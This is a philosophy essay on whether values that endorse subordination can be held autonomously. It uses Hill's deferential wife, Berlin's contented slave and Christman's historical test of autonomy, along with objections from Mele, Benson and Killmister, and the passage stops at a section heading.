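# Procedural and substantive tests of whether values were formed autonomously

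## What do the contented slave and the deferential wife put in question?

In moral and political philosophy, autonomy means self-government. A person is autonomous when she acts on values, motives and preferences that are her own. Immanuel Kant used the word for the will's power to give itself the moral law. The personal autonomy that most philosophers now discuss covers whatever a person wants or cares about, moral or not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* dates the present discussion to the 1970s, when Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed, roughly, that a person acts autonomously on a desire if she endorses it at a higher level, by wanting it to move her.

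People get most of their values from parents, schools, churches and neighbours, so a theory of autonomy has to allow that a person can make an inherited value her own. This is harder to judge when she has inherited a belief that her own interests count for little. Some people sincerely endorse lives of subordination, and philosophers disagree about whether such people's values are their own. Two examples recur in the debate: a wife who defers to her husband in everything, and a slave who wants nothing that slavery denies him. Some philosophers look for the answer in how the person came by the value, or in how she would regard it if she thought it over. Others hold that no such test is enough, and that a theory must also state which values or social conditions are incompatible with autonomy.

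### The two cases

The deferential wife comes from Thomas Hill's *Servility and self-respect* (1991), first published in 1973 in *Women's Liberation*, a themed issue of the philosophy journal The Monist. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and has sex whenever he is in the mood. When he can get a more attractive job in another city, she moves willingly and treats her own friendships and her feelings about where to live as unimportant by comparison. Hill rules out several easy explanations. She loves her husband, but love alone does not explain what she does. She is happy, but that is not why she serves him, and the two have not agreed that he will give way in some areas and she in others. She tends not to form interests, values or ideals of her own, ranks those she does form below his, and is glad and proud to live this way.

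Hill's question was moral. Something seems wrong with the deferential wife's attitude, yet if she sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else appears to have grounds for complaint. He answered with an argument about self-respect. Writers on autonomy later took up the example, and Michael Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, narrows it for their purposes. He stipulates that the wife defers under no threat of violence or of a ruinous divorce, and that she has not chosen deference as the best of a bad set of options. He admits that this is unrealistic, since many women who enter unequal relationships do so because social norms have made the alternatives worse. But a woman who grudgingly accepts such a role is like someone who hands her purse to a mugger, because her problem is her options and she has internalised nothing. The deferential wife would choose deference even if she had better options.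 Garnett argues that if she is oppressed at all, the oppression must lie in her values or in how she acquired them.

The contented slave belongs to an older argument about political freedom, whose best-known source is Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford. Berlin distinguished negative liberty, the absence of interference by other people, from positive liberty, or being one's own master. He then considered defining negative liberty as the ability to do what one wishes, a definition he attributed in effect to John Stuart Mill. On that definition, a person can become freer either by removing an obstacle or by dropping the wish it blocks. Berlin called the second method a sublime form of the doctrine of sour grapes, after the fable of the fox who decides that he never wanted the grapes he cannot reach. He noticed that philosophies recommending it tend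 to flourish where public life has become cruel or hopeless.

Berlin then imagined a tyrant who conditions his subjects until they lose their original wishes and embrace the life he has devised for them. By the definition, he has liberated them. They may well feel free, as the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, once a slave, felt freer than his master. But Berlin thought the tyrant had produced the opposite of political freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) makes the same point with a perfectly contented slave, who can satisfy every desire he has, yet people think of slavery as the opposite of freedom.

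Theorists of negative liberty avoid calling the contented slave free by defining freedom as being unprevented from doing whatever one might want, rather than only what one actually wants. The slave is then unfree, because someone would stop him if he ever wanted to leave. Some theorists of positive liberty instead accept that the slave has become freer by wanting less. The revised definition doesn't help with the deferential wife. Under Garnett's stipulations, nobody would stop her if she wanted a different life, so she is already free by that definition. Anyone who still thinks that she fails to govern herself has to explain the failure by something other than interference from others.

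Berlin also gave a reason to be wary of looking for it inside her. Once a theorist divides the person into a higher self that knows what is good and a lower self that merely has desires, a ruler can claim to speak for the higher self and coerce people while telling them he is setting them free. The two warnings are in tension. The tyrant's subjects show that a person's actual wishes are a poor guide to whether he is free, but other people's claims to know his real wishes have historically been a worse one.

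John Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, tried to heed both. He imagined a woman whose culture drilled into her that women should aspire to nothing except humble domestic service. She now lives in a society full of opportunities, with a husband who abuses her but tells her that she may leave whenever she likes. She stays, and ignores every reason people offer her for living differently. Without making any claim about what she ought to want, Christman counted her unfree because the process that gave her these desires never allowed her to reflect on them in the light of reasonable alternatives.

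### What self-government requires

Most theories of autonomy combine two kinds of condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) calls them competency and authenticity. Competency is the ability to run one's own life, which requires rational thought, self-control, and freedom from debilitating illness and systematic self-deception. Authenticity usually requires that a person reflect on and endorse the desires she acts on. In Frankfurt's influential version, she must identify wholeheartedly with the desire that moves her.

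The deferential wife in Hill's example seems to meet both conditions. Nothing in the description suggests that she reasons badly or lacks self-control, and the philosopher Andrea Westlund has remarked that she seems unambivalent about her role. If identifying wholeheartedly with a desire makes it one's own, then her desire to defer is her own. The same is true of a slave who has come to embrace his position without reservation.

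Judgments about autonomy can also differ in scope. Local autonomy concerns a single value, choice or trait, while global autonomy concerns a person's life over time. Someone addicted to cigarettes may be unable to govern her smoking and still be autonomous in general. The reverse matters more for the slave and the wife. A woman might autonomously choose a deferential marriage and still govern little of her life within it. Garnett defends a view of this kind, on which the choice can be fully autonomous but the life chosen cannot. Two people who seem to disagree about whether the wife is autonomous may therefore be judging different things, one her choice and the other her life.

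Basic autonomy also differs from ideal autonomy. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of someone who can speak for herself and answer for what she does. On any plausible theory most adults have it, and it protects them from unchecked paternalism. Ideal autonomy is an aspiration that few people, or none, fully achieve. Saying that the deferential wife falls short of the ideal therefore doesn't set her apart from most people, but denying her basic autonomy means treating her, for some purposes, like a child.

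Garnett presents the theoretical difficulty as a dilemma. Suppose that self-government means government by the self, and that the self consists of the attitudes a person actually has and stands behind. Human psychology is so pliable that deference can be among even the deepest of these attitudes, in which case the deferential wife's life expresses her autonomy. Suppose instead that a theorist denies she is autonomous because the norms she lives by are false. The theorist must then explain why a false belief about her own worth is a failure to govern herself, having conceded that the belief belongs to her deepest self. Without that explanation, the theorist seems to be describing some other good instead of autonomy.

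### Procedural, weak substantive and strong substantive accounts

Philosophers usually classify theories of autonomy by how much they require beyond a process of reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* divides them this way into three groups.

On a procedural account, a value counts as a person's own because of how she formed it or how she would reflect on it, whatever the value is. Marilyn Friedman, who holds such a view, considers a woman who stays with an abusive husband out of religious or moral convictions about marriage. Friedman grants that reflection in such conditions is less likely than usual to reveal what a person really cares about. But if the woman's convictions pass the test of reflection, her decision to stay is autonomous, even if she sees that staying endangers her future autonomy and values other things more. Friedman adds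 that people who reject norms that devalue autonomy are more autonomous than people who live by them, so the wife in her example meets the threshold for autonomy but is not fully autonomous.

A strong substantive account directly limits what a person can autonomously value. If, on such an account, a preference for subservience can never be autonomous, then the preference of the deferential wife in Hill's example is not autonomous, regardless of her childhood or her powers of reflection.

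Weak substantive accounts fall between procedural and strong substantive ones. They include some normative requirement but don't list forbidden values. Trudy Govier and Carolyn McLeod, for instance, tie autonomy to moral attitudes towards oneself, such as self-respect or a sense of one's own worth. A person who met the requirement could in principle value anything. Whether the deferential wife meets it depends on how we interpret her pride in serving.

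Theories of autonomy also differ on the role of other people and social conditions. Almost everyone accepts that these have causal effects. Parents and teachers help a child develop the skills of reflection, and an oppressive upbringing can stunt them. On a causal view, they have no further role, so a woman from the harshest background could still be fully autonomous if her capacities were intact. On a constitutive view, some social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Susan Brison holds that a person makes a particular choice autonomously only if she has a wide enough range of significant options at the time, and strength of mind cannot make up for missing options. Marina Oshana applies the constitutive view to whole lives and concludes that slavery is incompatible with autonomy.

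Because the early procedural theories put no limits on the content of a person's values, writers often use "procedural" and "content-neutral" interchangeably, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. However, a theory can be content-neutral without being procedural. Brison's requirement excludes no values, but it concerns the chooser's surroundings, not how she reflects. Westlund also allows that women can be freely committed to norms that subordinate them, provided that they are answerable to others for the commitment. This account is content-neutral too, but it makes a relation between people part of the definition of autonomy.

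Diana Meyers combines procedural and substantive elements in another way. She analyses autonomy as a set of skills for discovering, defining and directing oneself, which people can use for any plan of life, good or bad. She also thinks that nobody can exercise these skills properly without self-respect, so Paul Benson has suggested that her theory has some weak normative substance, although it doesn't restrict anyone's goals.

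A theorist can also look for autonomy where procedural theorists do, in a person's history and capacities, without being content-neutral, which would mean leaving the content of the person's values unrestricted. Susan Wolf describes JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up admiring his father and adopting his values. She judges that JoJo is neither free nor responsible, because his upbringing has destroyed his capacity to tell right from wrong. She appeals to his history and capacities, as a procedural theorist would, but the capacity she requires is one for getting morality right, and nobody can apply her test without some view of what is right.

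### Why anyone wants neutrality about content

One motive for content-neutral theories is respect for different ways of living. Some feminist philosophers distrusted the idea of autonomy because they associated it with the self-made man, who needs nobody and owes nobody anything. On a content-neutral theory, a preference for family life and mutual dependence can be as autonomous as a preference for solitude, and a person can keep the religion of her birth as autonomously as she can abandon it. Uma Narayan describes the women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that this restricts their education and movement and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty and social standing it gives them. Narayan objects to treating such women as dupes. A theory that classed their values as alien to them because of what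 those values are would ignore how the women have weighed the benefits against the restrictions.

This consideration supports a good deal of neutrality, though perhaps not complete neutrality. A theorist who excluded only a preference for servitude would still allow most of the variety that people want to protect. Fabian Freyenhagen has similarly argued that a weak substantive view can fit a liberal state if reasonable people of different outlooks could all accept the values built into it.

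A second motive is the fear of paternalism. Frankfurt and Dworkin developed their theories partly to say which decisions deserve protection from interference, and they answered that a decision deserves it when it is rooted in the person's own commitments, even if others think those commitments foolish. If the definition of autonomy includes a list of acceptable values, whoever writes the list can take that protection away from people who disagree with it. Berlin, who had in mind reformers who mould people for their own good, quoted Kant's remark that paternalism is the greatest despotism imaginable. Narayan guards against this more than most, counting any normal adult's choice as autonomous unless the person is seriously impaired or has been literally coerced. As a result, nearly all the troubling cases, including Hill's deferential wife, count as autonomous by default. The argument from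 paternalism also assumes that if a value is not a person's own, others may override it, but a theorist could accept that the value is not her own and still deny that others may override it.

The remaining reason is that governing oneself is conceptually distinct from choosing rightly, which Benson describes as the difference between self-rule and right-rule. When people make cruel or self-destructive choices, the choices are ordinarily still theirs, which is part of why others hold them responsible. If only good values could be a person's own, nobody could go wrong autonomously, and the word "autonomous" would add little to "right". This reason is harder to set aside than the other two because it does not depend on how states behave or on how much diversity one wants. It is also the source of the second half of Garnett's dilemma. Anyone who restricts content has to show that the excluded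 values interfere with governing oneself, not merely that they are bad.

### Content, formation and circumstances

A test of autonomy might judge what a person values, how she came to value it, or the conditions in which she now lives. In real life, problems with all three usually occur together. Oppressive societies tend to instill subservient values by crude methods and then punish anyone who abandons them, so it is easy to condemn all of this without noticing which part undermines autonomy. The philosophers' examples are useful because they separate the three. Berlin discusses two different slaves, one whom a tyrant has conditioned and one who has trained himself, in the Stoic manner, to want only what he can have.

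| Case | What the person values | How the value arose | Present circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill's wife, with Garnett's stipulations | Serving her husband, whose interests outrank hers | Left open | No coercion, and better options than a forced choice |
| Christman's woman in the new society | Remaining subservient to an abusive husband | Fierce training that gave her no chance to weigh alternatives | Many opportunities, and leave to go |
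| The conditioned slave | Only what his master allows | Deliberate manipulation | Slavery |
| The self-schooled slave | Only what he can have | His own discipline, in response to having no way out | Slavery |

A theorist who judges the content of values will group Hill's wife with Christman's woman and ignore the difference in what is known of their pasts. If the test considers only circumstances, both slaves fail and both women pass. If it considers how the values were formed, Christman's woman and the conditioned slave fail. The self-schooled slave is harder to classify on this last test, because he carried out the process himself but would never have begun it if he had had more options.

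Hill's deferential wife is an even harder case for theories that judge autonomy by how a value was formed, because Hill does not describe her past. Garnett observes that she may have acquired her deference through the same upbringing and education by which people acquire all kinds of fundamental values. If so, her history may contain nothing that distinguishes this value from the others. A test that looks only at history can then count her deference as non-autonomous only if it identifies a fault in how she acquired it that ordinary upbringing does not share.

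## Can reflection on one's own history show that a value is not one's own?

A theorist needs an account of how anyone's values become their own before she can criticize how a deferential wife became deferential. The early procedural accounts relied mainly on a person's present attitudes. Christman developed his historical test in response to objections to these accounts, and much of its detail makes sense only as an answer to those objections.

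### Why present endorsement is not enough

A smoker may crave a cigarette and also wish she didn't. Frankfurt's test of wholehearted identification depends on such desires about desires. Dworkin's early formula, which Christman quotes, requires a person to identify with his desires, goals and values, and adds that nothing may have influenced this identification in a way that makes it alien to him. Dworkin evidently saw that someone could manipulate what a person identifies with. But the formula doesn't explain what makes an identification alien, and he later revised it.

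Friedman and Meyers describe reflection more fully. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Friedman holds that reflecting on a desire may leave a person committed to it, opposed to it or half-hearted about it, and that a choice is autonomous when it accords with desires the person has endorsed. The reflection need not be conscious or deliberate, and people can attend to what they care about through feelings and imagination. A wife who has never deliberately examined her marriage may still have reflected on it in this sense.

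For Meyers, the authentic self is whatever emerges, and keeps changing, as a person uses her skills of self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction. She argues that upbringing develops these skills unevenly. In her account, Western girls learn an emotional receptivity that helps with self-discovery but hinders self-definition and self-direction, while boys' upbringing tends to have the opposite effect. On this view, a deferential wife might know her own feelings well but be poor at deciding what to do about them.

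The Encyclopedia places Friedman and Meyers closer to Christman than to Frankfurt, because they require a process of reflection over time, whereas Frankfurt requires only a certain structure of attitudes at a given moment. Still, anyone who reflects must use standards she already has, and a critic can ask where she got them.

Asking what makes a desire a person's own leads to a regress. Suppose that a wife wants to defer to her husband and also wants this desire to move her. If the higher desire makes the lower one hers, something must make the higher desire hers too, and a third desire would only raise the question again. A theorist can stop the series at some level, but must then explain why the desires at that level are her own. Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) calls these difficulties the regress problem and the incompleteness problem. Frankfurt answered that a decisive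 identification ends the series. Christman considered taking "decisive" to mean that there are objectively good reasons for the person to identify with the desire, whatever she knows or wants, but rejected this reading because it would detach autonomy from the decisions and judgments of real people.

Killmister's *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation* retells Alfred Mele's example of manipulation involving two philosophers. Ann works long hours out of enthusiasm and has no outside interests. Beth values a rounded life and limits her hours. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has someone secretly alter her brain to make her values match Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and is just as enthusiastic. If autonomy depended only on present attitudes, the two women would be equally autonomous, which Mele expects his readers to find unbelievable.

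Some philosophers have resisted the conclusion that Beth's history matters. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, notes that Frankfurt, in writing about free action, seems to accept that such pairs do not differ. David Shoemaker places the difference in the present, suggesting that a victim of mind control cannot critically examine or change the implanted motives. Weimer answers that a manipulator could leave his victim able to reflect but make the new values so central to her identity that she would start from them whenever she evaluated anything else. That description also fits Hill's deferential wife, who treats her friendships as unimportant beside her husband's career.

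Requiring a desire to fit the rest of a person's character doesn't solve the problem either. Friedman once proposed that a person is autonomous when her motives, intermediate standards and highest principles are integrated, with no level having final authority over the others. Christman objected that brainwashers could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires, and that she might then develop her whole life coherently in the direction they had set.

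### Christman's three conditions

Christman concluded that a theory of autonomy should examine how a desire formed, and not only how the person's desires are arranged at one moment. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out the resulting test. A person P is autonomous relative to a desire D on three conditions:

1. P attended to the process by which D developed and did not resist it, or would not have resisted it if P had attended to it.
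2. P's lack of resistance, whether actual or hypothetical, did not come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. The self-reflection in the first condition is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

A person resists a process, in Christman's sense, when she is moved to try to counteract it. She attends to the process when she has available a reasonably full description of the reasoning or causes that gave her the desire. She need not have had any say in it at the time. Christman regards some of his own basic traits as autonomous, although he had no say in them as a child, because he does not object, looking back, to the way his upbringing produced them. He asks a person to judge the process rather than the outcome, so in the case of love it matters how she came to be in love. He says that the model assumes an adult whose childhood was not manipulative,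 and admits that this assumption is highly artificial. This matters here because people who endorse their own subordination have often learned to do so as children.

The condition about inhibiting factors stops the regress. It requires only that drugs, emotional stress and other things known to cloud reflection were absent, so nobody has to choose the standards by which she reflects, and then the standards for that choice. Christman makes an exception for people who choose to expose themselves to such factors, provided that their reflection was not clouded when they made that choice.

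Christman deliberately requires only minimal rationality. A person's beliefs must not be manifestly inconsistent, and her preferences must not be circular. She does not need good evidence for her beliefs or correct values. The deferential wife may be wrong to think that her interests count for less than her husband's, but that mistake alone would not make the value any less her own. Christman argues that if freedom required correct values, we would have to settle deep moral disputes before we could say whether anyone was acting freely, and in practice nobody waits for that. He adds that a person who does wrong deliberately has a valuable capacity to govern herself, which a person who does the same wrong under hypnosis lacks.

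Christman calls his account content-neutral. He thinks that for any desire, however slavish, we can imagine circumstances in which someone would have good reason to form it. Likewise, whatever method of forming desires a critic says destroys autonomy, Christman says he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her desires formed that way. Killmister finds this hard to reconcile with Christman's list of inhibiting factors, which seem to undermine autonomy whatever the person thinks of them. The exception for factors a person has chosen to be exposed to removes much of the conflict. A smoker who soberly hires a hypnotist to rid her of the craving has chosen the exposure, unlike someone hypnotized without her consent.

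Christman also applied the test to the slave who has trained himself, like Epictetus, to want nothing that slavery prevents. He counted as a restraint whatever blocks desires that a person formed autonomously. If the slave stopped wanting to leave only because of the pressure of his chains, through a process he could not have resisted, the chains still restrain his earlier desires, and he is no freer than he was. Christman contrasted him with a Tibetan monk who has meditated for years in a single room and will never want to go out. Chaining the door would not reduce the monk's freedom of action, because the chain played no part in his contentment. The philosopher Richard Arneson held instead that a contented slave is no freer than a miserable one, even if he removed his desires by reflective self-change. Christman suspected that such doubts arise because we find it hard to believe that anyone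 could be truly indifferent to locks and chains.

The monk is the easier case, since he lost the desire to leave long before anyone chained the door. The self-schooled slave willingly imposed on himself the mental discipline that ended his wish for freedom, but he would have resisted slavery if he could. Whether he fails the test therefore depends on whether "the process" covers only his mental exercises or also the enslavement that gave him a reason to begin them. Christman evidently intends the wider reading, but the three conditions don't specify how far back the process extends.

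### Mele's addict and Christman's reply

Mele objected that a desire with a faultless history may not be the person's own now. In his example, as Weimer recounts it, Alice, a specialist in addiction, decides after careful thought to make herself addicted to heroin so that she can observe the effects directly. Once addicted, she learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised and rationally judges that she should get rid of the desire at once, but she can't. She developed the desire autonomously, and on Christman's three conditions it would still be autonomous for as long as she had it.

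Mele argued that Christman had conflated developing an attitude autonomously, possessing it autonomously, and being autonomous with regard to its influence on one's behaviour. He proposed an extra requirement about the present. A person autonomously possesses a desire during some period only if she can shed it then or does not rationally judge that shedding it would be best.

Mele also questioned Christman's claim that conflict among a person's desires makes her action unfree. Christman had discussed a sprinter who cannot help lunging forward when the gun goes off. He thought her irresistible desire to run would make her unfree only if it overcame other desires to stop. Mele supposed that a shout gives the sprinter a faint desire not to start. Because spectators have played pranks before, she has already decided to ignore such shouts, and she runs. Mele saw no loss of autonomy in this. By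 the same reasoning, a deferential wife's decision to move away with her husband could be autonomous even if she occasionally wished to keep her own friends.

Christman partly conceded the point, telling Mele in correspondence that he wanted the rationality requirement to apply to a person's present state as well as to her reflection on the past. Alice would then presumably fail the test, because her craving conflicts with her considered judgment. In his published reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman extended the test from desires to values, character traits and other psychological states. He also named two problems he had not solved. The first is that a hypothetical test is fragile, because many irrelevant accidents could affect what a person would have done if she had reflected. The second is that a person's view of a trait can differ from her view of its origin, as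 when someone loves being able to play the piano but hates the methods of the teacher who taught her.

Weimer thinks Mele's extra requirement is still too weak. He describes a second researcher whose addiction has left her willpower intact but destroyed her ability to think about whether she should stop. She could carry out a decision to quit, but she will never reach one. Weimer therefore requires that a person also remain able and disposed to review an attitude rationally when unexpected evidence calls for it. She need not be able to drop her values at will. Martin Luther could govern himself even if he truly could do no other, but we would begin to doubt that he did if he had been unable to take in proof that the passages he relied on were forgeries. Without deciding whether deference is bad, we could ask whether a deferential wife would notice that her husband had become cruel, and whether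 she could reconsider her marriage because of it.

### Non-alienation

Christman later revised the test in a way that deals with the piano teacher example. The new version depends on how a person regards the trait itself, given what she knows about its origin. *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* describes an imagined revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If the discovery would make her disown her devotion, her autonomy is in question. Someone else may think her parents were too strict but still accept the character she ended up with.

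*Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes the full version from Christman's 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*. This version applies to a person's basic organising values and commitments, and it has five conditions. Two concern competence. The person must be able to form effective intentions on the basis of the value, and she must have a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other motives. The other three concern authenticity. We imagine her reflecting on the value in a sustained way, in a variety of conditions, and in light of an adequate description of how it arose. She must not then be alienated from it, that is, feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life, as organised by her practical identity over time. Nothing may distort this imagined reflection.

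A person alienated from a trait in this sense feels constricted by it, as if by an external force, and wants to repudiate it and resist its effects. Non-alienation therefore requires less than Frankfurt's wholehearted identification, but more than admitting that a trait is, unfortunately, part of who one is. Most people have mixed feelings about parts of themselves, and Christman thinks that accepting this with irony may even be healthy.

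Christman's definition of alienation requires both a negative judgment and a negative feeling, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes either to be enough. A wife who believes that she ought to obey her husband but feels trapped whenever she does is therefore alienated from her deference by the encyclopedia's definition but not by Christman's. Christman gives a reason to take such feelings seriously. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude loves his cousin Sue, but his Christian upbringing leads him, on reflection, to describe the love as friendly concern. Christman uses the case to explain why critics doubt that a person's reflective judgments always represent her. The wife's considered approval of her submission could mislead her in the same way.

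The new test handles Alice easily, because she already repudiates her craving, but it does less well with Beth. Weimer points out that a person's reaction to learning her history depends on her present mental structure. Beth might be grateful to the dean if she learned what he did. Christman's 1991 test gave a better answer, since the earlier Beth valued her free time and would have resisted the change if she had known of it. A woman who learned deference in early childhood had no settled outlook beforehand from which to resist it, so neither version of the test can be applied from an independent point of view.

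Quante's first objection to non-alienation concerns how much alienation rules out autonomy. Christman sometimes speaks of alienation and sometimes of deep alienation. If any alienation rules out autonomy, the test is about as demanding as the wholehearted identification it replaced. If only deep alienation does, almost everyone passes except people too divided to function. Most actual ambivalence falls between these extremes, and Quante finds no way to classify it using the definition.

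He also asks whose standards govern reflection that never takes place. If we use the person's own psychology, the test may wrongly approve her values for the same reason that her actual reflection would. If we use general assumptions about what human beings need, the result no longer depends on her life story, which the test was meant to examine. A reviewer of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews worried that someone who has never questioned anything could count as fully autonomous so long as she would not be alienated if she did. The reviewer also worried that when reflection is only hypothetical, other people have to judge what she would conclude, which fits badly with Christman's wish to let people speak for themselves. The reviewer would require at least a little actual reflection. Christman has some reason to hesitate, because reflection can do harm. In his example, a woman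 announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner. Even if she has decided to stay, her announcement may damage the relationship.

Quante's most radical objection is that a person who condemns one of her own traits is exercising autonomy by doing so. He thinks she can lose autonomy because she is unable to change the trait or because the conflict damages her capacity to act, but not because she judges the trait negatively. The dispute is partly verbal. An unwilling addict may evaluate his addiction autonomously without being autonomous in relation to the craving, and Christman too says that an autonomous person must be able to alter the traits that repel her. But Quante also draws the practical conclusion that we should stop looking for a complete set of conditions, presume that adults are autonomous, and give up the presumption in a particular case only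 when someone produces a good reason. In the case of Hill's deferential wife, her critics would then have to say what went wrong.

### Two deferential wives

Suppose Clara and Edith both live exactly as Hill's wife does. Clara's parents took her out of school early and punished her for asking questions. They told her that women who lived differently were wicked, and made sure she never met any. Edith's parents also taught her that a wife should defer, but she had a good education, argued with friends who disagreed, and spent several years earning her own living. She knows she would probably think otherwise if she had grown up elsewhere. After considering all this, she still believes that deference is the right way for her to live.

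Neither woman resisted the development of her deference, we can suppose that neither would have, and both have consistent beliefs. They differ on the second condition of the 1991 test, because Clara's lack of resistance came about under influences that prevented her from reflecting, while Edith's did not. By that test, only Edith's deference is autonomous. Christman's woman in the new society fails for the same reason as Clara. Christman later included among the distorting factors an education that severely limits the chance to raise questions and reach minimally independent conclusions.

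Edith also passes the 2009 test, but Clara's result is harder to determine. If her upbringing destroyed her general capacity for critical reflection, she lacks competence and fails. If the capacity survived, we have to imagine how she would react if she reflected without the distortion. She fails if she would be horrified, but she might, like Edith, look at the whole story and keep the value, and then her deference would count as autonomous despite her upbringing. So Clara clearly fails the 1991 test, but whether she fails the 2009 test depends on how badly her upbringing damaged her or on a guess about how she would respond.

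Christman accepts the result for Edith. He thinks women in oppressive societies can autonomously accept their conditions, which is one reason he disagrees with Oshana. His test also partly answers Garnett's point that a deferential wife may have acquired her values through ordinary upbringing. Ordinary upbringing usually leaves a child able to question what she has learned, but Clara's upbringing did not. If a woman's upbringing did leave her able to question it, Christman does not object to how she became deferential.

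### The student who wants the right look

Paul Benson objected in 1991 that oppressive socialisation can work without stunting anyone's reflection so obviously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of an eighteen-year-old college student who excels in her studies, has many friends and leads an active life. Yet she regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and she spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure. A natural explanation is that she has absorbed the fashion industry's norms and ties her worth to her appearance.

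Benson argued that Christman's test gives the wrong answer about a girl socialised to believe that her looks measure her worth. The norms go so deep that it is implausible that she resisted the process by which she acquired them, or would have resisted had she been aware of it. She may be glad that somebody taught her to care about her looks, because the socialisation that gave her the value also shaped her reaction to it. If her desire is not autonomous, as Benson believes, the no-resistance condition cannot show it.

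Christman had used almost the same argument against Robert Young, who proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after becoming aware of the socialisation behind it. *Autonomy and Personal History* replies that conditioning could be strong enough to make a person identify with the desire even when she knows its source. Christman's account improves on Young's largely through its further conditions, above all the one about factors that inhibit reflection. His answer to Benson must therefore also rely on those conditions, but it isn't obvious that anything inhibits the student's reflection, since she is not drugged, frightened or uneducated.

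Killmister defends Christman on this point. If the student has absorbed only one set of oppressive norms, she has other beliefs and values from which to criticise them. She can ask how caring so much about her appearance fits with what she thinks of her friends, or with her pride in her work. If she does this and keeps the norms, Killmister thinks they have become authentically hers. If instead all of a person's beliefs and values come from indoctrination, there is no other self that the indoctrination has suppressed. To insist that those values are not the person's own is to assume a true self that existed before society shaped it, which most of Christman's critics say they don't believe in.

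The defence is persuasive for someone who compares her values, but less so for the student, because we don't know whether she has done this. She may be able to criticise the norms but never do so when she thinks about her appearance, perhaps because the subject makes her ashamed. Shame could prevent an intelligent person from reflecting on one subject without damaging her ability to reflect on others. Killmister doesn't think reflective endorsement settles the question either. She holds that Christman's conditions need strengthening and that even a stronger version would not be sufficient for autonomy.

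### What makes reflection adequate

A defender of Christman could say that such shame is an inhibiting factor. Christman's examples of inhibiting factors include uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs, torture, intimidation and the lack of a minimal education. In a passage from the 2009 book that Killmister quotes, he explains the general idea as freedom from conditions "that we independently know effectively prevent minimal self-understanding". Because we must know this independently, we can count shame as inhibiting only if we have evidence that it stops people from examining themselves, of a kind that would apply equally to a student ashamed of her faith or her politics. We may not infer that someone's reflection was faulty merely because she still wants the right look afterwards.

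The answer to Benson therefore depends on whether absorbing the norms has left the student unable to think clearly about her appearance, and whether psychologists could establish this without first condemning the norms. If both are true, her desire fails the test. Otherwise it passes, and Christman would have to accept that she is autonomous with respect to it. Killmister complains, with some justice, that Christman leaves a good deal unsaid. He mentions manipulation as an inhibiting factor without saying what counts as such. Her example is Meredith, who decides to have breast implants after her older partner says that he would find her more attractive with larger breasts. Killmister argues that we can't tell from Christman's account what further facts about Meredith would settle whether her partner, or her culture, had manipulated her.

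In his later work, Mele tries to test for autonomy without relying on the person's own reaction. According to Killmister, he denies that an attitude is autonomous if it came about in a way that bypassed the person's capacities for controlling her mental life and she is practically unable to shed it. He makes exceptions where she arranged the bypassing herself or had other uncompelled attitudes that supported the new one. His example is a child whose parents describe the torments of hell so vividly that she can never afterwards question her religion. A wife's deference would also fail the test if she learned it before she could assess it and now can't give it up, however content she is. But Killmister points out that children also acquire their respect for evidence and reasons before they can assess it, and most adults can't shed that either. Taken strictly, Mele's condition would make the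 attitudes on which self-control depends non-autonomous. This is another form of Garnett's difficulty about ordinary upbringing.

Christman's word "adequate" also applies to the history that the person considers. She doesn't need complete knowledge of herself, because Christman asks only for piecemeal reflection, on one trait at a time. Christman's 1991 article in *Ethics* lets her consider the process under any description that she can understand and that does not plainly conflict with a verifiably true description at a deeper level. Under this generous condition, the choice of description can decide the outcome. Benson's student might feel nothing on hearing that she learned about fashion from her friends and magazines, but feel disgust on hearing that companies make money by keeping girls dissatisfied with their bodies. Both accounts may be true. The later requirement that she reflect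 in a variety of conditions helps somewhat, since a reaction that lasts through several tellings of the story is better evidence of her attitude than a reaction to one of them.

### Staying in an abusive marriage

Adequacy is also a matter of degree, which Friedman emphasises more than Christman does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that for Friedman the capacity for critical reflection can be more or less sophisticated, depending partly on a person's upbringing and education. Two women who stay with abusive husbands out of conviction may thus both pass her threshold, even if one has thought much more carefully than the other. Meyers recognises degrees for a different reason. She thinks that oppressive socialisation may leave a woman skilled at particular decisions but narrow the options she considers on questions about her life as a whole, such as whether to have children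 or a career.

Friedman and Christman could disagree about such a wife. Friedman holds that coercion makes reflection less reliable without ruling out autonomy, whereas Christman counts intimidation as a distorting factor when it prevents someone from considering alternatives. If the husband's violence has made leaving unthinkable to her, then on Christman's account her acceptance of the marriage is not evidence that she would accept it on adequate reflection. If she has considered leaving despite the violence and still believes that her vows bind her, both philosophers can count her decision as autonomous.

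Besides reflection, Friedman also considers whether people reject norms that devalue autonomy, and she ranks those who clear the threshold partly on that basis. Edith could think about her marriage as carefully and independently as anyone, and Friedman would still rank her below a woman who had reflected equally well and decided against deference.

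## Does the feminist intuition show that some values cannot be held autonomously?

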